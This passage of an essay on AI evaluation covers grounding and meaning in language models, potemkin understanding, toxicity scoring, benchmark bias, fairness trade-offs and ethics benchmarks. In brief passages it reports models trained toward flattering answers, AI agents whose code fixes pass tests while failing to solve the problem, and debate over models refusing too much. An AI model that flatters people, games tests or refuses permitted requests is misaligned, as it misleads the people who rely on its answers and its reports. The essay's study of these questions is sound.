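2. A language model trains only on form, the observable part of language, such as marks on a page.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the relation between expressions and intents.
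4. A learner without that relation will eventually give itself away, because people keep having new things to say.

If the first three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning. The fourth, that a sensitive enough test would reveal this, has become harder to defend. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that models were already giving plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore retell the story so that the people on the islands may never notice the switch. In that version, good answers cannot show whether the octopus means anything by its messages.

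Bender and Koller support the third premise with an example from programming. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They say it would be unfair to ask the model for a program's output, because its training data lacks the link between programs and their effects. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller conceded that a model could learn some of the meaning from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. But unit tests are text, so this concession weakens the claim that text alone can never be enough.

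### Meaning through relations between concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the first premise in 2022, arguing that the meaning of a concept comes largely from its role among other concepts. Someone who knows what "bachelor" means knows how it relates to "unmarried" and "male", and much of the meaning of "larger" comes from the comparisons it lets us make. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers, called vectors, and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. These vectors capture many of the relations that Piantadosi and Hill describe.

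*Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends a similar view using the work of the linguist Witold Mańczak, who regarded language as the totality of texts. On this view, the need for "grounded meaning" comes from critics' theories, not from language itself. Models make factual mistakes because they model only language, not the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that relations between concepts are sufficient for meaning, because indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent. For example, a network with "left" and "right" swapped throughout has the same internal relations as ours. Something outside the network has to determine which one fits the world.

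They do accept that relations between words carry information about the world. In an experiment they describe, Patel and Pavlick gave language models small grids made of text characters, with labels such as "left" or "north" for the position of one character. After seeing examples of only some labels, GPT-3 could label new grids and use related labels missing from the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grids. It had apparently learned much of the structure of spatial language from text. But the examples linked the words to the grid, so the experiment does not show that relations between words are enough without such a link.

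### Meaning through training and use

In their reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning needs a link to the world, but argue that the way developers train models provides one. They draw on theories of how brain states come to represent things. Roughly, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and a history of selection or learning gave the state this function. Some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they respond to edges and evolution selected them for that. The history explains how a representation can be wrong, since a state can fail to perform the function it acquired. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it doesn't have the function of indicating it.

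The people who wrote a model's training text were in contact with the world, so the text carries information about it. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models trained this way can have the right sort of history for their internal states to refer to things, even if they never process images.

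How well this works depends on what the feedback rewards. If people prefer true answers, training may give a model's internal state the function of tracking facts, but if they prefer flattering ones, the state may acquire a different function. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave that open, claiming only that a model's words can refer to things, and they expect understanding to require more.

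*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get around the grounding problem by training on content that people have already connected to the world. Models go wrong when they produce claims that the human sources do not support, such as a refund policy that appears nowhere in a company's documents. This explains why a model's sentences can be meaningful to us and still be false.

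### What pictures and tools change

Developers now train the leading models on more than form, using pictures, human feedback and tasks in which a program checks the result. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text, and they allowed that photographs or records of interaction could teach meaning. They gave saying how many dogs in a picture are jumping as an example of an impossible task, but it is now possible for models that can take in a picture together with a question about it. A coding agent can also run a Java program and read the output, which the imaginary Java model could not do.

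*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, describes external tools as giving a system direct contact with the world. The octopus argument therefore does not show that today's multimodal, tool-using systems lack meaning. It still applies to a model trained only on text prediction, if the argument's other premises are true.

Training a model on pictures as well as text does not prove that its words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to predict these recordings would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. But it would still be connecting recordings with each other, and we would still have to explain how any of them came to be about footballs. They conclude that sensory data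 is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

Some evidence also suggests that multimodal models organise meaning differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that models and people associate with abstract concepts, as well as their ratings of such concepts. On the ratings, even the best of 21 models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and multimodality did not close the gap. This shows that models and people use concepts differently, though both could still have a link to the world.

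### Correct definitions without the concept

A model could have all the contact with the world it needs and still misuse a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by first asking why exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand what a haiku is, but people tend to make a few predictable mistakes. A student who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every poem, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose it.

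To make this precise, they define an interpretation $f$ as a rule that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or a poem, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of items for which

$$\big(f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S\big) \Rightarrow f = f^*.$$

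A person who gets every item in $S$ right must therefore understand the concept. But a model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, so it could get every item right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

They conclude that human exams are valid for models if models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. An exam can still work for a model that makes errors no person would make, as long as those errors also cause the model to fail. The harm arises when a model passes the exam and then makes such errors.

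The team tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The team treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The team then checked whether the models could use the concepts.

| Task after a correct definition | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
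|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing between two options would give a rate of 1. In one case, according to PPC Land's *AI models fake understanding while failing basic tasks*, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then suggested "soft" to rhyme with "out". When the team asked, the model correctly answered that the words did not rhyme.

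Another experiment tested whether nine models gave consistent answers. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one was an example. Halving the doubled scores shows that the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate ranged from 32% for GPT-4o to 1.5% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

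The team also had models write new questions related to MMLU questions they had answered correctly, answer these and grade the answers. The grades differed from what the team expected about 31% of the time. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked its own answer as wrong. Some of the other disagreements may come from how the team scored the test. The team also told models to insert a subtle error into an answer, and expected the grader to reject the result. If the model failed to insert a real error and the grader rightly accepted the answer, the team still counted this as misunderstanding.

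### Whether the failures are unlike human ones

The team did not give people the same tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people, and misusing a concept after defining it is not unique to AI. The post probably goes too far in suggesting that the doubling was meant to inflate the results, since the paper states what it doubled. The post's table also halves the writing and editing rates, which the team never doubled.

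Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about definitions with a further analysis that required models to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. This improved performance on later questions only modestly, so the weakness of definitions as a test does not fully explain the models' errors. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but did not measure how often people make them.

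Some tasks may have been difficult for reasons other than the concept being tested. Two of the models failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the writing tasks about psychological biases. The game-theory tasks often added conditions, such as requiring every number in a payoff table to be different. A model might understand the concept and still break one of these conditions.

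All the models are also old, so the rates do not describe current ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a related gap in somewhat newer models, between judging whether an answer is acceptable and listing all the acceptable answers. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing than at judging, and Opus 0.08 lower. Both had a large gap on code. This is weak evidence of potemkins in current models, because the models were tested with reasoning switched off and people also tend to find recognising an answer easier than producing one. It does suggest that ability at one task need not carry over to a closely related one.

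*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compares models' errors directly with people's. It recreated ten types of visual illusion that 256 people had judged in an earlier study, and measured how many more errors occurred when a shape's surroundings were misleading than when they were helpful. In their own answers, current Opus, Sol and Gemini models showed 1%, 8% and 20% of the human effect. Their estimates of how many adults would give each answer showed 65% to 85% of it. Because these models can largely predict how illusions affect people but are much less affected themselves, a test designed around human errors of this kind would reveal little about their vision.

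Language gives a different result. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and five families of models on seven difficult kinds of sentence. Garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", lead readers to a wrong interpretation at first. GPT-5 got only 46.8% right on these, but 93.7% on the other kinds. Larger models were more similar to people in which kinds were hardest for them. Researchers therefore have to check how well a human exam suits models separately for each subject.

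Even a clearly non-human error does not show that a model lacks a concept altogether. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who infer this from failures on particular tasks, because cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. Potemkins show only that passing an exam can overstate a model's grasp of a concept, but that is enough to cast doubt on the exam.

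### What a system must have to understand

Critics and defenders of models can agree on all these results but still disagree about understanding, because they may mean different things by the word. Chen and colleagues distinguish two main accounts. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do, while on a model-based account it consists in what the system contains, such as an accurate representation of how the parts of something depend on one another. This internal "world model" is different from a language model as a whole.

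They compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, has a table of past measurements and gets 83% of test questions right. The second, EQUATION, calculates

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ the time. It ignores air resistance and gets 76% right. Someone who equates understanding with the benchmark score will prefer LOOK-UP. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands falling objects better because it represents the relation between time and distance.

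An ability-based account can reach the same verdict if it counts more than one test. LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION succeeds. Similarly, a model that defines a haiku but cannot write one lacks an ability, so we can criticise potemkins without looking inside the model.

The accounts differ more when a model performs well throughout. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that models match people at judging how acceptable a sentence is, and outperform them at making verbs agree with their subjects, but process language in strikingly different ways. On an ability-based account, the models would understand these aspects of language. On a model-based account, they might not, but defenders of that account would have to explain why understanding requires internal processes like ours, since a different process could represent the same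 grammar accurately.

Looking inside a model can strengthen or weaken the case that a good score reflects understanding. Chen and colleagues describe a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where researchers found signs that the model represented the state of the board. Another model predicted taxi routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. However, such methods work only under limited conditions and can be unreliable. Even an accurate internal map is not enough for understanding if the system never uses it.

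Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that people sometimes add to either account. One is the right history of contact with the thing understood, which the octopus lacks. The other is subjective experience, which a mother has in mind when she tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. A benchmark score can amount to understanding only on an ability-based account without these requirements, and on any other account it is at most evidence of understanding.

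### When a text has two good readings

So far, the correct answers have not been in dispute. But in *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what people ask AI to write or discuss has no single correct answer. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, which humanities scholars use to explain what makes one reading of a work better than another.

Suppose a benchmark asks whether Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* condemns racism, and the reference answer is "yes". There is a good case for this answer. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is a sin, but he decides to help Jim anyway, believing he will go to hell for it. Readers can see that the morality Huck was taught is corrupt.

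The last chapters also give good reason not to answer with a plain "yes". Tom Sawyer knows that Jim is already legally free, but keeps this secret so that he can stage an elaborate escape, and much of Jim's suffering is played for comedy. How much weight these chapters deserve depends on how one interprets the whole novel, which depends in turn on how one reads these chapters. Scholars call this mutual dependence of part and whole the hermeneutic circle.

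Kommers and colleagues identify three features of interpretation that a single reference answer leaves out, and the novel illustrates all of them. Meaning depends on context (situatedness), so a pupil who hears the book's racial slurs read aloud today relates to it differently than a reader in the 1880s did. Several readings can be legitimate at once (plurality), because communities bring different values to a text. Readings can also conflict without anyone needing to settle the conflict (ambiguity), and an answer that settles it may be a worse account of the book.

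Exact matching gives full marks to a model that answers "yes" without a reason and none to one that argues well for "no". Using readers' opinions in place of a fixed answer does not solve the problem. Suppose 60% of informed readers say "yes" and 40% say "no", and the test compares a model's answer with that of a reader chosen at random. A model that always says "yes" will score 60%. A model that gives the two answers in the same proportions as the readers will match on average only

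$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52,$$

or 52% of the time. Accuracy therefore rewards a model for never giving the minority reading.

Comparing whole distributions of answers would remove that incentive. Johnson's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Measuring the machine*, proposes such a benchmark for values, based on the World Values Survey. But a model could match the readers' 60–40 split by choosing at random with those odds, without being able to defend either reading of the novel.

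A benchmark can still mark a model wrong for misstating a text's plot, for example by saying that Huck hands Jim over to his owner. Kommers and colleagues agree that we can judge interpretations, but point out that our judgements depend on assumptions. Their complaint also has little force against tests of arithmetic or of whether software works.

They are less convincing when they describe the attention mechanism as the hermeneutic circle in action. Attention relates the words of a text to one another, which does not amount to revising a theory of what a novel means. Their criticism of benchmarks does not depend on this comparison, because a single reference answer to the question about Twain would be inadequate even if a person were taking the test.

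### What a better benchmark could settle

Potemkins, where a model answers benchmark questions correctly without understanding the concept, are the problem that better test design could do most to address. A benchmark could require a model to define a concept, recognise it, use it and stay consistent when judging its own work, and give credit only if it does all four. Its makers could also choose questions that expose the mistakes models make rather than those students make. But they have no complete list of models' mistakes, and a new model may make different ones. A pass would therefore be good evidence about the abilities tested, but it would not guarantee understanding, as a keystone must.

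For the question about Twain, test makers could say which readers they have in mind and what the answer is for, then have people judge the model's reasons. This would measure something closer to skill in interpretation, but it would be slower and harder to reproduce, and two competent judges might give the same response different marks.

A benchmark could also test some effects of a model's connection to the world, such as whether the model can pick out a coconut in a photograph. But if the connection depends on the model's history, a benchmark cannot establish that it exists. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. It has never met another patient, Alex B., but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. It would answer every question about the two women's problems in the same way, so no test of its answers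 could show that it understands only one of them. If we think it understands only Alex, we are relying on the record of whom it has talked to. That record may matter a great deal to a patient who wants to be understood, even though it makes no difference to someone who only wants good advice.

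## The value judgements inside benchmark concepts

Calling a comment toxic is both a description and an objection. Philosophers use the term "thick concept" for a concept that combines description and evaluation in this way. "Open-minded", for example, describes how people respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. Intelligence, fairness, safety and harmlessness are thick concepts too, and researchers build benchmarks for all of them. Someone has to decide what deserves praise or blame before these qualities can be measured.

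### Whether a test of intelligence can be value-free

In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests and conclude that neither can be free of values. Someone has to decide which abilities count as intelligence, and that decision depends on what the test is for. Binet and Simon wrote the first IQ test in 1905 to find pupils with learning difficulties, so the relevant abilities were those that schools valued.

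Later psychologists tried to replace the everyday notion of intelligence with a statistical one. Spearman's *g* is the hidden factor supposed to explain why scores on different mental tasks correlate. But researchers calculate *g* from a set of tasks that someone chose, and they have long worried that a different set would give a different *g*. Defenders of IQ tests also point out that scores predict health, education and careers, which are worth predicting because people value them.

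Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li largely accept that choosing a question for ethical reasons does not make the answer ethical. A charity may count malaria cases because it cares about children, but its count is still right or wrong. They say that once people have settled what to measure and how, only evidence should decide the result. But they argue that with a thick concept, such as toxicity, values also affect what gets counted. Counting toxic comments requires deciding which conduct to object to, whereas the charity can count malaria cases without deciding whether malaria is bad.

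### How one tool came to define toxicity

For nearly ten years, the usual way to measure toxicity was Perspective, a free online tool from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29.

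Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. But the annotators who labelled the training examples were told that either condition was enough. If two friends trade crude insults about each other's football teams and both enjoy it, their messages are toxic under the annotators' rule but not under the published definition, because nobody is likely to leave. Which rule is better depends on whether the objection is to rudeness itself or to driving people away, and more labelled examples would not settle that.

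Jigsaw also had to choose the annotators but did not document who they were. In its own early tests, the tool rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flagged African-American English too often, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Outsiders can measure these disparities but cannot trace them to the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. To its credit, Jigsaw published the failure with "I am a gay man" and ran a public competition to fix it. Hartmann and colleagues warn that closed rivals may be no better, since nobody can inspect them.

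Researchers then had to pick a pass mark. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of whether models produce offensive text, counted a prompt as toxic if its score was above 0.5. Other studies used 0.7. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is toxic, $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ the cost of a miss, flagging the comment does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

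A threshold of 0.5 implies that wrongly flagging a harmless comment is as bad as missing a toxic one. A moderator who thinks a miss is four times as bad should use a threshold of 0.2.

It is also doubtful that the scores are probabilities of this kind. *RealToxicityPrompts* treated them as such, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw set the scale using a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, a comment with a score of 0.7 would have about an 11% chance of being toxic, even if the tool had been perfectly calibrated on the original data.

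Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without version numbers, so the standard changed without public discussion. When researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic, and a published toxicity ranking of 37 models came out in a different order. Some developers also used Perspective to filter training text, which hides its mistakes. If the tool wrongly flags a dialect, filtering removes that dialect from the training data, and the model then gets a good toxicity score partly because it doesn't write in that dialect.

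Researchers knew about many of these problems. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* admits that it lacks clarity about who decides what is toxic, and explains that its team chose Perspective, whose faults were well studied, over newer tools that might be better but were largely unproven. That reasonably justifies using Perspective in 2022, but not treating its scores as the truth. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) says that nobody can rigorously specify adherence to ethical and social norms, but still uses Perspective to measure toxicity.

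*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that Perspective's users could not change its definition of toxicity. Some newer classifiers let users write their own definitions. Someone still has to decide what to object to, but if a researcher publishes the definition, readers can disagree with it.

### Whose knowledge a benchmark covers

Values obviously affect toxicity scores. They also affect tests of plain facts, because test makers have to decide which facts to ask about. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviews the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and analyses the people, places and religions mentioned in 20 of the datasets.

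The questions lean towards men and the West. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions taken from Google searches, 56% of the locations named are in the United States. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets that could be checked. In CommonsenseQA, 179 questions contain "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". These include questions where gender makes no difference, such as what a man working on a sculpture is practising.

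Of the 29 papers that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information, and none reported the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. All but one of the 30 benchmarks are in English only, though just 12 of the papers state their benchmark's language. With so little information, Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the annotators' backgrounds caused the skews.

A skewed dataset can suit its purpose. DROP, a test of reasoning over paragraphs, uses history articles and reports of American football games, which are full of numbers to add and compare. But if 80% of a benchmark's questions are about the West and 20% about everywhere else, the skew matters when people read the score as a measure of general knowledge.

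| | Western questions | Other questions | Score with an 80–20 mix | Score with a 20–80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 67% |
| Model B | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Model A wins on the published benchmark but loses badly on the reversed mix. A British quiz company might sensibly prefer the first mix, while a health service in Kenya would want neither. No mix is neutral, since even weighting regions by population assumes that each person's questions should count equally.

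### Why no score can say which kind of fairness to want

When judging fairness, people can agree on the data and on every definition and still face a conflict. For example, a tool that predicts which defendants will commit another crime might be tested on two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate of reoffending is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, 80% of the people the tool flags reoffend (its precision), and it misses 20% of those who will reoffend.

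| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The tool is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, it is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B.

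Better programming of the tool cannot remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the four quantities are tied together by

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}),$$

where FPR is the false positive rate, $p$ the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If precision and miss rates are equal but base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless every flag is correct. A more precise tool narrows the gap. At 95% precision the rates would be about 4.2% and 1.1%, but one is still four times the other.

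One could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but by the formula the tool would then miss 80% of group A's reoffenders. Or one could keep the miss rates equal and set the false positive rate at 5% for both groups. Then 94% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 80% in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be mistaken.

This dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova found that both were right. The recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the formula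 gives black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white ones.

A benchmark can report all these rates accurately without settling which of them ought to be equal. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Equal precision matters to a judge who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, while equal false positive rates matter to people who will not reoffend and want the same protection from being wrongly flagged.

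The choice can be based on what happens to people who are flagged. If they get longer sentences, a false positive is a serious wrong, and a higher false positive rate in one group means that its members who would not have reoffended serve more time on average. If they get extra support, a miss may be worse. People still have to weigh one error against the other. Chouldechova cites estimates that in criminal justice a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. By the earlier formula, a court would flag anyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending on the lowest estimate, and anyone above about 6% if a miss is 15 times as bad.

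### Criteria fixed by the task and criteria people must settle

Lotfi and colleagues use the fairness result to argue more broadly that tests of capability differ in kind from tests of alignment, safety and interpretability. Whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is asking, and the rules of Go are fixed before play begins. But there is no agreed account of what makes a system safe or aligned, so people have to work one out by deliberation. Until they do, nobody can check whether refusal rates or bias scores track the real goal. For example, a model's accuracy on the bias test BBQ can rise because the model has become better at reading. The claim is plausible for Go and for fairness, but many of the things people want from AI lie somewhere between the two.

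A translation that drops "not" from a contract is wrong by any standard, but other choices depend on what the translation is for. The French phrase *il pleut des cordes* literally means "it is raining ropes". "It's pouring" is better in a novel, while a language teacher may want the literal version. Bilingual readers who agree on what both English sentences mean can still disagree about which is the better translation if they don't know its purpose.

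*Code that a maintainer would merge.* Programming benchmarks often score code with automated tests, which don't cover everything a maintainer considers before merging it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 fixes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors, where the fix had not solved the underlying problem. Those errors are matters of fact that the tests failed to catch. (Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audits showed, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change.) Other rejections depend on how a project wants its code written, which its maintainers decide and could change. METR adds that the agents could not revise their work after feedback,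 as a human contributor would, so the result is not a fixed limit on their ability.

*Refusing dangerous requests.* Suppose someone asks a model which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, and a few may want to hurt someone. How many askers are malicious and how much the answer adds to what a web search would tell them are factual questions. But people who agreed on both could still disagree about how many well-meaning people should go without an answer to prevent one poisoning. This case fits the claim best, but even here, once a developer has written down a refusal policy, whether the model follows it is a factual question.

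The blogger andreiski, in *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, argues that there is no sharp line between "objective" and "subjective" tasks. People will probably never agree about free will, but they can tell a careful argument for it from a careless one, so the subject has standards. Mathematics also involves choices about what to value. Euler's formula says that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is two, as with a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2). The formula fails for a solid with a hole through it, so when someone produced one, mathematicians had to decide whether it counted as a polyhedron. They revised the definition, the theorem and the proof together.

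These examples count against a difference in kind between whole fields. They count less against the narrower claim that particular disagreements differ in kind. The test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the score. They would not disagree about who won a game of Go, but they might disagree about whether a model refuses too much. Most benchmarks involve some of each kind of disagreement, and their makers can say which is which. This is compatible with Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, because treating Go as a sign of intelligence takes a value judgement even though seeing who won does not.

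### Whether anything could measure how ethical a system is

People have to settle the criteria for safety, but LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical.

Their main reason is that a benchmark needs correct answers. Some researchers have looked for these in moral dilemmas, such as whether a driverless car should hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. But philosophers designed such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so the dilemmas have no agreed answer. The Moral Machine, an online game, collected people's opinions on many such crashes, including whether to spare the young or the old. A car that always made the choice most players preferred would match their opinions, but majority opinion doesn't by itself make a choice right.

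A dispute about whether moral facts exist underlies this. Moral realists think that "murder is wrong" is true whatever anyone believes. Others think that such sentences express attitudes, or that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take sides, but they point out that anyone who scores a model's ethics has implicitly assumed that the realists are right. They add that even if there are moral facts, no dataset can cover the endless variety of rare situations, and a rare ethical failure may be disastrous.

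The point about rare situations limits every benchmark, including tests of driving or medicine. It is a good reason not to infer too much from a high score, but it doesn't show that the test measures nothing. The point about moral facts is stronger, but it still leaves something to measure. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that rival moral theories often recommend the same action, though for different reasons. A model that helped a user torment a child for fun would fail under almost any of these theories. A benchmark of such cases could expose some bad systems without settling the dispute about moral facts. It could not show that a passing system was ethical, or rank two systems that disagreed about hard cases.

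Other researchers want to measure moral competence, the ability to reach acceptable answers for appropriate reasons. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a paper in *Nature* calls for such tests before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as who gets an organ transplant. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the risk raised in the *Nature* paper as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

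*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five skills: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. Two judges could agree that a model had overlooked a promise, or had failed to ask whether a patient consented, even if they would decide the case differently. *MOREBENCH* (2025) likewise scores how a model reasons and allows for more than one set of values.

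These tests still contain judgements about what is relevant. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that some poor results came from marking schemes that left out reasonable points. When leading models wrote their own schemes, they included 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human ones. This is good evidence that models can notice what people notice, but not that they give each consideration the right weight. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that tests define moral competence differently and reach different conclusions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so one set of answers may not show how it will respond next time.

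LaCroix and Luccioni propose asking how well a system matches particular values instead of whether it is ethical, which requires researchers to say what the values are and whose they are. This makes measurement much easier. Suppose a hospital's transplant policy says that a patient's income must not affect priority. Testers could write 200 pairs of cases that differ only in income and count how often a model changes its recommendation. If it did so in six pairs, they could report that it broke the rule in 3% of them. A model could score equally well on the same kind of test at a hospital that gave priority to the rich, so the score would not show whether a policy was just or who should have the authority to write it.

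## Accountability and the authority of scores in law

If a hospital's model wrongly moves a patient down the transplant list, the hospital can say that the model follows hospital policy in 97% of test cases. But the patient will want to know why the model got their case wrong and who can correct it. Lawmakers have begun to mention benchmarks in rules for holding AI companies and public bodies to account, so it matters how much accountability a score can provide.

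### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

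Accountability differs from transparency, accuracy and liability, though it is easy to confuse with them. Transparency means that others can get information, but an agency could publish its software and every test result without having to answer questions about them. Accuracy is how often decisions are right, and even a very accurate system may leave people no way to challenge its mistakes. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty for harm. It can be one of the consequences an accountable actor faces, but an insurer may settle a claim without anyone explaining what happened, and a minister may have to defend a failure in parliament without owing any money.

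Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The agency's software wrongly counts a single back payment from her employer as monthly income and rejects her claim. In tests, the software decided 97% of past cases correctly.

| Part of accountability | What the woman needs | What the 97% score provides |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone who must answer for the refusal, whether the agency or its supplier | Nothing |
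| Forum | A tribunal that can hear her case | Nothing |
| Explanation | The reason for her refusal | A reason why the agency chose the software |
| Judgement | A ruling on whether the refusal was lawful | Evidence on whether choosing the software was reasonable |
| Consequences | Her benefit, and a repair to the software | A partial check that the repair worked |

The score is weak evidence even about the agency's choice. If the agency decides 40,000 claims a year and refuses 10,000, an accuracy of 97% means 1,200 wrong decisions. Those could all be payments to people who don't qualify, which would make every refusal right, or they could all be refusals, which would make 12% of refusals wrong. With separate error rates for payments and refusals, the tribunal would know how the errors were divided. But to decide her case, it has to determine whether the back payment counts as income under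 the rules, and that doesn't depend on the other 39,999 claims.

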